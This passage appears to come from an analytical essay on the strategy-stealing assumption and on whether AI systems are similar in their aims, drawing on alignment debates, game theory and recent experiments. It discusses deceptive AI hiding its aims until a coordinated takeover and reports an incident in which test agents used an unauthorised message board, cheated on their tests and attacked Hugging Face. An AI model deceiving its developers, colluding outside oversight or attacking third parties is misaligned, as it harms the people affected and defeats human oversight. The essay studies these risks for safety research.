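Other studies find similar patterns outside exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors can be highly correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who picked random probabilities between 40 and 60 percent would have almost perfectly correlated errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) provides stronger evidence, though from a narrow field. It examines the features that four models attribute to 300 writing systems. The models wrongly attribute the same features to them, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 after a correction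 for how common each feature is.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that AI models are similar because developers train on much of the same internet text, fine-tune with similar kinds of human feedback and use similar architectures. The shared text and similar architectures would affect rivals even if they never copied each other's weights. But Goel and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that replacing the standard transformer with a newer design called Mamba may not be enough to make models more diverse.

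### Similar words, ideas and aims

Different AI models give similar answers even to open-ended requests, where similarity might be expected to be lower because there is no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 such requests, such as for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and scored how close the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a model from DeepSeek and one from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

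Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the comparison behind this result. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Human answers to the same requests would show how unusual that convergence is, but nobody has collected them. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its reference point is not a matched baseline.

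Schaeffer and colleagues also found a lot of repetition. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers included a river. But of the 12 topics they tried, time drew some of the least diverse answers.

Models can also agree in wording without agreeing in ideas, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) argues about computer programs. In programming contest entries since 2019, the paper finds more and more authors using 42 as the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Language models have probably helped to spread this old joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but the choice of seed has nothing to do with how the program solves its problem.

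Systems with the same ideas can still have different aims. An aligned system and a deceptive one may give the same answer, the first because its user needs it and the second because a wrong answer might lead its developer to retrain it. Conversely, two aligned assistants that represent a buyer and a seller will recommend different prices. None of these measurements can distinguish such cases, so they are much better evidence that systems share knowledge and style than that they are similarly aligned.

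### Preferences that pass from model to model

Research on *subliminal learning* comes closer to measuring motives. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered "cats".

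Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point of the teacher and student. The small change to the teacher's weights that makes it love cats also slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those numbers by making a similar change, which makes it love cats too. A student that starts from different weights has to imitate the numbers in some other way, and Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between models with different bases.

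Later results differ on how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a little transfer from Qwen to Llama. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that loved cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

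Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. Their controls were students that learned from a teacher without the preference. The table shows the share of students that were more likely than any control to name the animal, and the typical size of the gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
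|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Teacher and student don't need to share any of these things for transfer to occur, but it is far stronger between copies of the same model. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they retrained all the weights, so it doesn't depend on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adding a small set of new weights and training only those.

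Abilities can be passed on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. A student model with the same base learned from these answers and became about 17 percentage points better at counting letters. A student with a different base scored 9.5 percent, barely above its control's 9.3 percent.

These experiments support Hubinger's argument about successors if a developer builds each new model on the weights of the last or trains it on the outputs of a closely related model. They give much less support to the idea that rivals who copy only each other's methods will build models with the same aims. Hubinger has a separate argument for that idea, which the experiments don't test. He thinks similar training favours the same simple substitutes for what people want, even in models that have had no contact with each other.

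They do create a difficulty for his reply to Shah. The students were trained only on numbers, yet they acquired a new preference as well as a new task, so fine-tuning can evidently do more than locate a task. But a preference for cats is very different from a plan to deceive one's developer, and the models that Tang and colleagues used were tiny.

### Aligned and misaligned systems side by side

If Hubinger is right about alignment, people with aligned AI will seldom face a rival group of misaligned AI systems, because nearly all systems will be aligned or nearly none will. (Shah remarked that someone who accepts this might see no point in thinking about strategy-stealing, though he didn't take Hubinger to be saying so.) Aligning the first advanced system also becomes crucial, since later ones will probably resemble it. Shah objected that this assumes systems will be alike over time, as well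 as at any one time. If people notice and correct faults in the early systems, the later ones will be different.

Other commenters suggested ways aligned and misaligned systems could coexist. A competitor might copy everything about the first system except its alignment, if that part was expensive and didn't improve performance. Hubinger answered that every developer wants an aligned system, and that the easiest and safest way to get one is to copy what others have done. Alignment methods might also work for some kinds of AI and not for others. People with well-aligned chatbots might then face a misaligned agent that a company had trained by trial and error to make money.

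In METR's 44 incidents, agents from more than one company acted against their users' wishes. But the number of incidents doesn't measure how often each company's agents do this, so it can't show that their models are equally aligned.

### Whether copies would cooperate

Hubinger expects AI systems with similar or identical weights to cooperate easily. Shah replied that the same argument would predict easy cooperation among humans, who are also built very much alike but often fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can have conflicting aims if those aims refer to the system itself. Suppose two copies of an AI both want "more computing power for me". "Me" refers to a different copy in each case, so whatever one gets the other loses. If both instead want as many factories as possible and don't care who builds them, their aims don't conflict.

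Hubinger agreed that AI systems would have some self-regarding aims, at least if their users do. An assistant that faithfully serves one company will oppose an identical assistant that serves a competitor. He thought such a conflict would be less dangerous than one between aligned and misaligned systems, because he didn't expect people to carry out crazy threats as much as a misaligned AI might. Another commenter thought that similar systems could check each other's intentions more easily, which would help them keep agreements. Easier checking would also make their threats more believable.

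An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how far AI agents can cooperate. The agents in the security tests were supposed to work separately. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that they found a message board that nobody had authorised and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of the 1,200 agents eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

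Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that he was struck by how the agents put collective efforts ahead of individual goals. In an example Mother Jones quotes, an agent wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own test. This is some evidence for Hubinger's view, since the agents worked together even though their aims referred to "me".

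But the agents didn't all behave alike, and about 500 took no part in the attack. A comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes the report's description of one agent that refused to participate at all after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. The incident also can't show how much of the cooperation came from similarity, because the agents also had similar tasks and a place to talk, and different systems might have cooperated under the same conditions.

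### Whether warnings would come early

Hubinger's most worrying conclusion is that a homogeneous takeoff would probably come without a *warning shot*, an incident in which a model already in use causes obvious harm through deception. A deceptive system might act before it was ready, either to avoid being replaced by its developer or to pre-empt another deceptive system. But if all the systems share the same aims, they can wait for the best moment and then act together.

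Shah thinks warnings can come in many ways that similarity between AI systems hardly affects. A system might be too incompetent to hide what it is doing, it might try a desperate plan before it is replaced, or researchers might expose it in a laboratory. He thinks similarity clearly reduces only the chance that one AI system exposes another. Hubinger disagreed about the first two, arguing that a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle and that a system has less reason to try a desperate plan if its successor will want the same things. Unlike Shah, he didn't count laboratory findings as warning shots.

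Shah also suspected that Hubinger's argument relied on a sudden jump from systems that can barely deceive anyone to systems that can take over. Another commenter thought no jump was necessary. Sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until enough of them have joined, so the captain may see no failed attempt even if discontent has grown steadily. Similarly, AI systems might learn to hide their aims and judge their chances before they were strong enough to take over.

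Shah estimated the chances of several kinds of incident in a takeoff without sudden jumps, assuming people had not yet solved the problem. He gave a 95 percent chance of minor incidents such as a personal assistant that lies about what it can do, 90 percent for offences like embezzlement, 60 percent for major damage that would be huge news, and only 20 percent for a failed attempt to take over the world.

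The attack on Hugging Face supports Shah's view that some serious warning would come. OpenAI was only testing the agents, but the company they attacked was real, and the attack became public. The attack doesn't settle what a more patient system would do, because these agents were trying to cheat on their tests and had no evident plan to wait for a better moment. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a major warning shot but added that it might be the last.

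A warning is also less useful if people can't find out what happened. The investigators had so many records to read that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. According to Mother Jones, they didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

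## Competition between projects: does a share of resources become a share of the future?

Christiano introduces the strategy-stealing assumption with an example in which people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 percent. He hopes that people could then expect at least 99 percent of the universe's resources to go to things they like. This isn't obvious, because the AI can put everything into one fixed goal, while people don't yet know what they want from the distant future and have to keep their options open.

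The argument starts by dividing the people into 99 groups with 1 percent of the resources each, which makes 100 parties of equal size, counting the AI. If each human group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry all 100 parties can expect the same share. The shares add up to one, so each party expects 1/100 and the human groups together expect 99/100, even if they don't cooperate.

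This argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever strategy the AI uses, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that would gain it about as much flexible influence. The conclusion is only about averages. If one of the 100 parties will take everything, and each is equally likely to do so, people have a 99 percent chance of getting everything and a 1 percent chance of getting nothing.

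Shah wondered how the world would get into this situation. He mostly worries about people deploying AI before they have solved alignment, and in that case he expects unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. But he could imagine a 99-to-1 split in a multipolar, continuous takeoff if people had mostly solved alignment and somebody still built an unaligned system by accident or out of malice. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* argues that because humanity has all the power today, AI systems can end up with it only if people first give some of it up irreversibly. People presumably don't want to do that, so they would have to make a mistake.

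### Taylor's theorems

Christiano takes the argument from Jessica Taylor, who worked it out for *unit-sum games*, in which the players' payoffs are never negative and always add up to one. Each of n players picks an action from the same set. Player i then receives a share sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), where a₁ to aₙ are the players' actions and x is some fact about the world that they don't know. The game is symmetric if the players' identities don't matter, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares. Every player belongs to exactly one coalition, whose members can choose their actions together, including by picking a joint plan at random. These games can have many players, who all move at once, unlike in Hex or gomoku.

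Taylor first showed that for any number of players and any ε > 0, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition of more than half the players can get an expected share of at least 1 − ε. For example, suppose each player names a number from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number split the prize equally. A majority coalition can draw a number at random and have all its members name it. Each outsider has only a 1 in 100 chance of naming the same number, so the outsiders together expect at most 1 percent of the prize. So no strategy can protect a minority in every such game.

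A large majority does have a guarantee. Suppose a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game, where k is a whole number greater than 1. Then, given the other coalitions' policies, it has a policy with an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever x turns out to be. For example, with k = 100, a coalition with 99 percent of the players against 1 percent has a policy with an expected share of at least 99 percent.

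The proof is the division into groups again.

1. Call the number of players outside the majority coalition m, and treat them as one coalition. The majority has at least (k − 1) × m players.
2. The majority forms k − 1 teams of m players each. Anyone left over does whatever they like.
3. Each team chooses its actions at random from the same distribution that the minority uses, independently of the other teams.
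4. By symmetry, each team expects the same share as the minority. That makes k equal shares in a total of at most one, so the minority expects at most 1/k and the majority gets the rest.

A small coalition may be able to spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it. This doesn't undermine the proof, because the teams share no secret plan that the minority could discover. Each team needs only as much coordination as the minority has.

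### A majority that loses

The guarantee rises in steps as a coalition grows. A coalition with two thirds of the players is guaranteed two thirds of the shares, but one with 60 percent is guaranteed only half. A game with five players shows that this isn't just a weakness of the proof.

Each of five players chooses red or blue. Those who chose the more popular colour pay 1 each, and those who chose the other colour divide the money equally. If everyone chooses the same colour, nobody pays. Suppose two players form a coalition, and one chooses red and the other blue. The remaining three lose money overall, even if they can see the pair's choices before making their own. If all three choose blue, four blues pay a total of 4 to the only red, and the pair gains 4 − 1 = 3. If two choose blue and one chooses red, three blues pay a total of 3 to two reds, and the pair gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The other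 cases are the same with the colours swapped, so the three players always lose at least 0.5 between them, although they are the majority.

In this form the payoffs add up to zero. Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 5 makes the game unit-sum. The pair then gets (2 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 1/2, and the other three players also get 1/2. Those three are 60 percent of the players, and half is exactly what Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

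Two of the three could copy the pair and do just as well, but both pairs' gains would then have to come from the third. The problem is this leftover player, not that the three are a majority, since with seven players a coalition of four beats a coalition of three. In Christiano's example, each of the 99 human groups matches the AI in size, so nobody is left over.

Taylor's theorem therefore supports only part of his argument. It shows that groups with the same opportunities can get the same expected share. The strategy-stealing assumption adds that human groups and unaligned AI systems have the same opportunities, which the theorem can't show.

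Taylor herself raised two difficulties. The majority has to know something about the minority's strategy before it can copy it, and the best way to gain resources depends on a group's circumstances. If a rival grows rich by buying land around its own harbour, an inland group can't do the same. It would have to copy how the rival turns circumstances into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to infer that from the rival's actions.

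### Why the world might be roughly symmetric

Christiano thinks that the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and on how much weight different preferences have. He thinks our actions hardly affect what is possible, because that depends mostly on the resources of distant stars. Colonising space sooner would give us more of them, but our choices today shift the date by only decades, which is very little compared with the billions of years that astronomical events take. He concludes that, apart from causing extinction, we mostly affect whose preferences count.

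Much of that weight comes from resources, and plans for acquiring resources are the easiest to copy. An aligned AI can make money in any way an unaligned AI would and put it in a different bank account.

Other plans are harder to copy. A group might give influence to people who share its values instead of keeping it. Another group can do the same only if its values are at least as common, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. Christiano also imagines a parliament with obscure rules that happen to favour one set of values. The members it disadvantages can't copy those manoeuvres, though a group of them might set up a different parliament. He admits he has no clean argument for the strategy-stealing assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and looks for ways it could fail.

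### Eleven ways to fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and the table groups ten of them by cause. The other is that civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations. He finds this possibility strange but doesn't think it breaks the assumption in any obvious way.

| Cause | Failures | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal ability to use AI and institutions | People can't align AI; effective institutions are easier to build for some goals than for others | Alignment is the most important failure of all; institutions are a real but smaller problem |
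| Vulnerability of humans and their values | Humans need protection; persuasion can change what they want; some values are easier to argue for; values drift between generations | Unequal persuasion matters more than fragility; drift between generations worries him much less than other kinds of drift |
| Threats and recklessness | Bargaining can reward threats; some agents don't mind risking the world | Threats might be a big deal; recklessness probably isn't |
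| Coordination | Agents with simple, explicit values can combine more easily | Probably not a big problem |
| Spending on the present | People care about more than their long-run influence | Probably a small effect, though he isn't confident |

If every very smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted that too. A smaller disadvantage could also be serious. As an invented example, suppose an unaligned AI doubles its resources every year, while people, who have to check everything their own AI does, double theirs every two years. The AI starts with 1 unit and the people with 99. After ten years the AI has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 units and the people have 99 × 2⁵ = 3,168, so the AI's share has risen from 1 percent to 24 percent. The AI overtakes the people in the fourteenth year.

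Christiano worries less about institutions because they are still weaker than the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees might be smarter than any individual, but most of its influence goes into wages and dividends that people spend as they like.

Human vulnerability creates a different problem, even for people with aligned AI. Suppose an AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants". An opponent doesn't have to defeat the AI if he can threaten Paul with an engineered plague, or talk Paul into wanting something else. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no human to protect, although it depends on complicated machinery that an enemy could attack. Paul could avoid manipulation by cutting himself off from other people, but he may not be willing to live like that. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that to compete, people might have to stay in a bunker, safe from germs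 and with little exposure to outside ideas.

Christiano ranks unequal persuasion above fragility because it doesn't require powerful AI. It might be easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to convince them of something more subtle. Values have also changed without anyone planning it. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for our century had no good way to bring them about. Christiano minds this less, partly because later generations may be wiser, and partly because our own values exist only because earlier generations gave way to later ones.

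Threats work better for the side with less to lose. Suppose that agents with values X hold 99 percent of the world and agents with values Y hold 1 percent. The Y-agents threaten to destroy everything unless the two sides split it evenly. If the X-agents give in, they keep 50 percent. If they refuse, they keep 99 percent unless the Y-agents carry out the threat. Giving in is better for the X-agents if they think the chance that the Y-agents would carry it out is above 1 − 50/99, or about 49.5 percent. The X-agents can't usefully make the same threat, because they would risk 99 percent of the world to gain 1 percent.

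Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, noticed a less obvious version of the same advantage. Everyone gains when somebody reduces the risk of extinction, but a small group has less reason to spend resources on this because it has a smaller share of the future. Small groups may therefore save resources by leaving the work to large ones. Christiano thinks recklessness matters little because it seems much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. When Dai pointed out that some people do want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, Christiano agreed that they have an advantage too.

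Coordination favours agents who can say exactly what they want. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples can merge into a single project that makes both in an agreed ratio. Two groups of people who haven't decided what they want must agree on how to govern whatever they build together. So the unaligned systems might form one very efficient coalition, while people couldn't form 99 equally efficient ones. One of Christiano's remedies is a lottery. If ten groups with 1 percent of resources each draw lots for the combined 10 percent, each keeps the same expected influence, and the winner can use the whole share without further negotiation. The groups can also delay the draw until they are wiser. The lottery works best among people who trust the winner to behave decently.

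An AI can gain influence if people spend a larger share of their resources on the present than it does. Suppose the AI puts all of its 1 percent of resources into long-run influence and people put in only a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI then accounts for 1 part of the 10.9 invested, and can expect about 9 percent of the future. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority could reduce by taxing savers. Dai found this too glib, since even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value.

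People may also refuse to use certain methods of gaining resources. Dai suggested that the most profitable strategy might involve creating a large number of suffering minds, and that an unaligned AI might choose such a strategy because people wouldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that an AI could do this on purpose, but he accepted that strong scruples about methods probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority agrees to crush anyone who lacks them.

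### Strategies that people can't follow

Dai's broader objection was that an AI that respects its users' wishes will do so even when those wishes are mistaken. An unaligned AI can plan far ahead with superhuman skill, so an aligned AI will fall behind if it has to wait for its users to work out which resources will be useful later.

Christiano replied that he imagines an aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, rather than watching the rival and copying each move. This would deal with Taylor's first difficulty, because nobody would have to discover the minority's plans. Even an AI that understood nothing about its user should do at least as well as one that looked for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals. If the user expected other parties' resources to turn out more useful, the AI could see that gathering the same kind would make the user better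 off.

Dai thought that knowing this might not help. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may see that the opponent is getting better positions and still be unable to stop it. The player's only hope is to hand every move to an AI that plays directly to win.

Handing every move to an AI is easy in chess because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. It's harder when the aim is to gain influence that the user can direct later. Christiano concedes that users may not be able to tell whether they are still in control. They would have to trust the AI's judgement about what they would think if they understood the situation, so his reply depends heavily on alignment being solved.

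### Christiano's verdict and his readers'

Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true", but is close enough to the truth that we can act as if it were true and then consider each way it could fail. He adds that a majority has better options than copying, since it can often stop a minority from doing something bad. He also likes the assumption because it sets a lower bar for alignment. If it holds, an AI doesn't have to know what a good future would be, as long as it doesn't put its users at a disadvantage.

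Many of Christiano's readers are less convinced. Under the post, 23 of them estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Their estimates range from 5 to 75 percent, with a median of 28 percent, and only four are above 50 percent. Kokotajlo gave 21 percent. The respondents are volunteers on a forum where people worry a lot about AI, so their estimates are little evidence of what experts in general think. But the post included Christiano's own list of ways the assumption could fail, and most respondents seem to have found that list more persuasive than his conclusion.

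### Games that everyone can lose

Taylor's theorem requires the shares to add up to one whatever the players do. Dai has since described two simple models in which they don't. In one, either player A or player B wins, or both lose.

| | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Payoff to B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender and let B win. If she presses the button, the game ends, with a 60 percent chance that she wins and a 40 percent chance that both players lose. If she passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing the button gives him a 60 percent chance of winning. If he also passes, each player has a 50 percent chance of winning.

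The way to solve such a game is to start from the end.

1. If B gets the button, pressing it is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. So he presses it.
2. A can foresee this. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her.
3. Pressing the button herself is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
4. Surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders.

B gets everything he wants, and nobody presses the button. A loses because she would be fairly content with B's victory and dreads a disaster, while B considers defeat as bad as disaster. If A also valued B's victory at 0, she would press the button at once.

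Dai attributes the result to the game's violation of the unit-sum condition. The game is also asymmetric, but changing one rule supports his explanation. If a failed press gave victory to the opponent instead of ruining both players, somebody would always win. Pressing the button would then be worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 to A. That is better than surrendering, and better than passing, which would be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 because B would still press. A's mild feelings about B's victory hurt her only if both players could lose.

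The other model is a race into space. Two sides each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Side A burns an amount c_A of its half on colonisation and side B burns c_B, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion. A ends up with

U_A = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A ÷ (c_A + c_B).

A does best when the gain from burning a little more equals the extra amount burned, which happens when c_B ÷ (c_A + c_B)² = 1. The sides are in identical positions, so both burn the same amount c, and the condition becomes 1 ÷ (4c) = 1. So each burns 0.25, or half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to burn next to nothing, each would have finished with almost 1.

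Greenblatt answered that if people had completely solved alignment, the situation would be mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares chiefly about the long run, because they would want long-run resources and the universe holds a nearly fixed amount of them. He allows a few exceptions, such as *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches. He also doubts that a race into space would use up very much of those resources. His impression, which he said he hadn't looked into seriously, is that a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum possible speed, so using more would hardly help.

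Another commenter agreed that beyond some point extra speed gains almost nothing. Dai replied that a side could instead spend the resources on more ships, or on warships to escort them. He added that a war could destroy much of what there is to win, and that resources may be worth more combined than separate. Nobody in the exchange had worked out the physics in enough detail to settle how much a race would waste.

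Greenblatt's point about probes needing few resources is a better reply to the race than to the button game. In the button game, B gains everything without destroying anything, because A believes B would take the risk. Easy negotiation doesn't help A much either, because no alternative would make one player better off without making the other worse off. If threats like this are possible, the more cautious or altruistic side is at a disadvantage, however little the two sides waste.

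The participants also disagreed about how people use the assumption. Dai is puzzled that so many AI safety researchers rely on it when technological races are plainly not unit-sum, and he mentions his own failure to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies. Another commenter replied that people who invoke the assumption usually don't take it for granted, but ask why it would fail in a particular situation and how large the effect would be. By this commenter's count, only two of the failures Christiano lists come from breaking the unit-sum condition. The reply is a fair defence of using the assumption as a checklist, but it doesn't defend arguments that need the assumption to be true.

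### Values that are costly to hold

In the race for the second galaxy, both sides waste resources, but neither falls behind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people often confuse this kind of waste with failures of the strategy-stealing assumption. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, he is fairly optimistic about waste that everyone would like to avoid, as in an arms race, because all parties have a reason to coordinate. He worries more about values that lose the competition because of their content.

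Carlsmith distinguishes between work, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a parent hires a guard to protect the children at night, the guard does the work, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith is sure that human labour can't compete with advanced AI in the long run. Human values needn't lose out as a result, since AI systems could do the guard's job. Alignment research tries to reduce the extra difficulty of getting an AI to pursue good aims instead of others. But even if that difficulty disappeared, the aims themselves could still make the AI less competitive.

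A utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips both need resources as a means to something else, so neither wants to burn a whole galaxy just to reach the next one slightly sooner. Carlsmith contrasts them with "locusts", agents that value consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. A locust would burn the galaxy for a 1 percent increase in speed, and nobody could bargain with it to prevent this, because it values the burning itself.

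Dai's race shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose side B is a locust and burns its entire half of the first galaxy. A could match the locust only by burning its own entire half, but it wants to keep something, so its best reply is to burn about 0.21 of the galaxy. A then wins 29 percent of the second galaxy and the locust wins 71 percent, although they started with equal resources.

Less exotic values can also put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or use strategies involving suffering or tyranny may lose to one that is willing to. Liberal societies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith thinks a hundred years covers only a small sample of the ways people could organise themselves. Some agents save effort by not caring whether their values change over time, and others save time by not stopping to think, even if they would regret their choices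 after reflection.

Locusts are less likely to win if whoever reaches a region of space first can defend it with few resources. A commenter under the talk put the chance of this at about 80 percent, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. People often tell Carlsmith confidently that defence has the advantage in space warfare, but he is less certain. He also thinks a universe of locusts might have some value, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and intelligent agents that can reflect on themselves may turn out to be conscious. Still, he doesn't want to risk unlimited competition, because he finds it plausible enough that it would be really bad.

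The obvious remedy is to stop such agents from arising or growing too powerful, by banning their creation or limiting military build-up, reproduction and the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The controls could become totalitarian, or stop people from learning and trying new things. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least against locusts.

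An authority able to enforce such limits everywhere would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It would also have to monitor itself because, as Carlsmith points out, conflict and selection can occur within a system as well as between rivals.

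## Why the question remains when there are no rivals

Christiano's 99 human groups compete with an unaligned AI. If a single project dominates and its systems are either all aligned or all unaligned, people either face no unaligned AI or have no aligned AI to compete with it. Shah could therefore imagine somebody seeing no point in thinking about strategy-stealing, because people would be safe in the first case and dead in the second.

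Under Hubinger's guidance, Shawn Hu wrote in 2021 about the various uses of the term "strategy-stealing", and met the same objection. A commenter listed cases where it doesn't matter whether the strategy-stealing assumption is true, including unipolar outcomes and worlds where every AI is misaligned.

The objection is right about rivals, and most of Christiano's eleven failures don't apply in a world without them. But the objection assumes that an aligned AI serves all of its users' purposes about equally well.

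### Two questions under one name

Dai noticed that Hubinger was using "strategy-stealing" in two senses, and Hubinger then separated them. The first is about all the agents in the world, and whether your AI can match what the others do. The second is about a single AI, and whether some values would gain at the expense of others if people made many copies of it and put them to work for many different values. Those values can belong to many people or to one person, so the second question applies even when there are no rivals.

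If everyone uses similar systems, the two questions have the same answer. Suppose everyone runs copies of one AI that is much better at making money than at protecting forests. People who want money will then gain resources faster than people who want forests, even though nobody has a better AI than anyone else. Similarity between systems therefore makes it more important that each system is equally good at pursuing different goals, although it seemed to make strategy-stealing irrelevant. Hubinger reports that Christiano also expected AI systems to be similar in alignment, but didn't think this made strategy-stealing unimportant.

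Hubinger also thinks that sorting AI systems into aligned and unaligned is too simple. He expects early advanced AI to try to do what its users want without necessarily working out what would be good for them. Such an AI is intent-aligned, but it can still shift influence towards whatever it is good at. His example is an AI that obeys Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and is far better at making money for Google than at improving the world.

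Shah said Hubinger's position made more sense to him once he remembered this second meaning. But he asked why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the aims it understands until it has figured out the others. They might be able to, but they would first have to find out which aims it was neglecting and by how much, which requires some way to compare its ability across very different goals.

### A contest without contestants

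Hu thinks the argument from game theory almost never applies directly to AI. He keeps from it the observation that success in competition often depends on controlling one key resource, and that a good policy for getting that resource is often easy to find, so nobody has to steal a strategy.

One of Hu's examples is StarCraft, a computer game in which players command different kinds of armies, move at the same time and can't see the whole map. The game meets hardly any of the conditions of the strategy-stealing argument, but experienced players still expect whoever has the larger income to win in the long run. Similarly, if several firms sell the same product and larger firms have lower costs, the largest will eventually take the whole market. More computing power may give an AI system a similar advantage, since it is useful for almost any goal.

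Hu applies the idea to goals within one AI's objective and to processes inside a neural network, so the parties to such a contest don't have to be agents. As an example of competing goals, suppose an owner tells an AI to maximise the sum of two scores, one for revenue and one for social good, and gives it 100 units of compute. Each unit adds either 3 points of revenue or 1 point of social good. The AI gets the highest total by using all 100 units for revenue, so social good gets none, even though nothing has acted against it. The result is the same if the owner counts each point of social good twice, because using all the compute for revenue still gives 300 points, compared with 200 for social good.

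Hu identifies the resource in this case as "ease-of-being-optimized-for". This is slightly odd, because one goal's ease doesn't reduce another's. The AI divides compute between the goals, and ease determines how. The split also depends on the rule the AI follows. If each extra unit of compute used for revenue added less than the one before, the AI might divide the compute between the goals. If the owner reserved half for social good, that goal would progress slowly but would still have compute. Hu's argument shows that goals can compete inside one project, but leaves open how often they will.

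### Counting bits

In December 2020, Hubinger proposed a definition of what it would mean for one AI system to treat different goals evenly. He started from *optimization power*, which Yudkowsky had defined in 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody is trying to bring about any of them. The optimization power of an outcome is then

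−log₂(probability of doing at least this well by chance).

Each bit halves the set of options. If eight outcomes are equally likely, the probability of getting the second-best or better by chance is 2/8, so achieving the second-best takes 2 bits. Ten bits correspond to about one chance in a thousand, and 20 bits to about one in a million. Hubinger applies the same formula to actions, ranked by a *utility function*, a rule that scores each action by how well it serves a particular goal.

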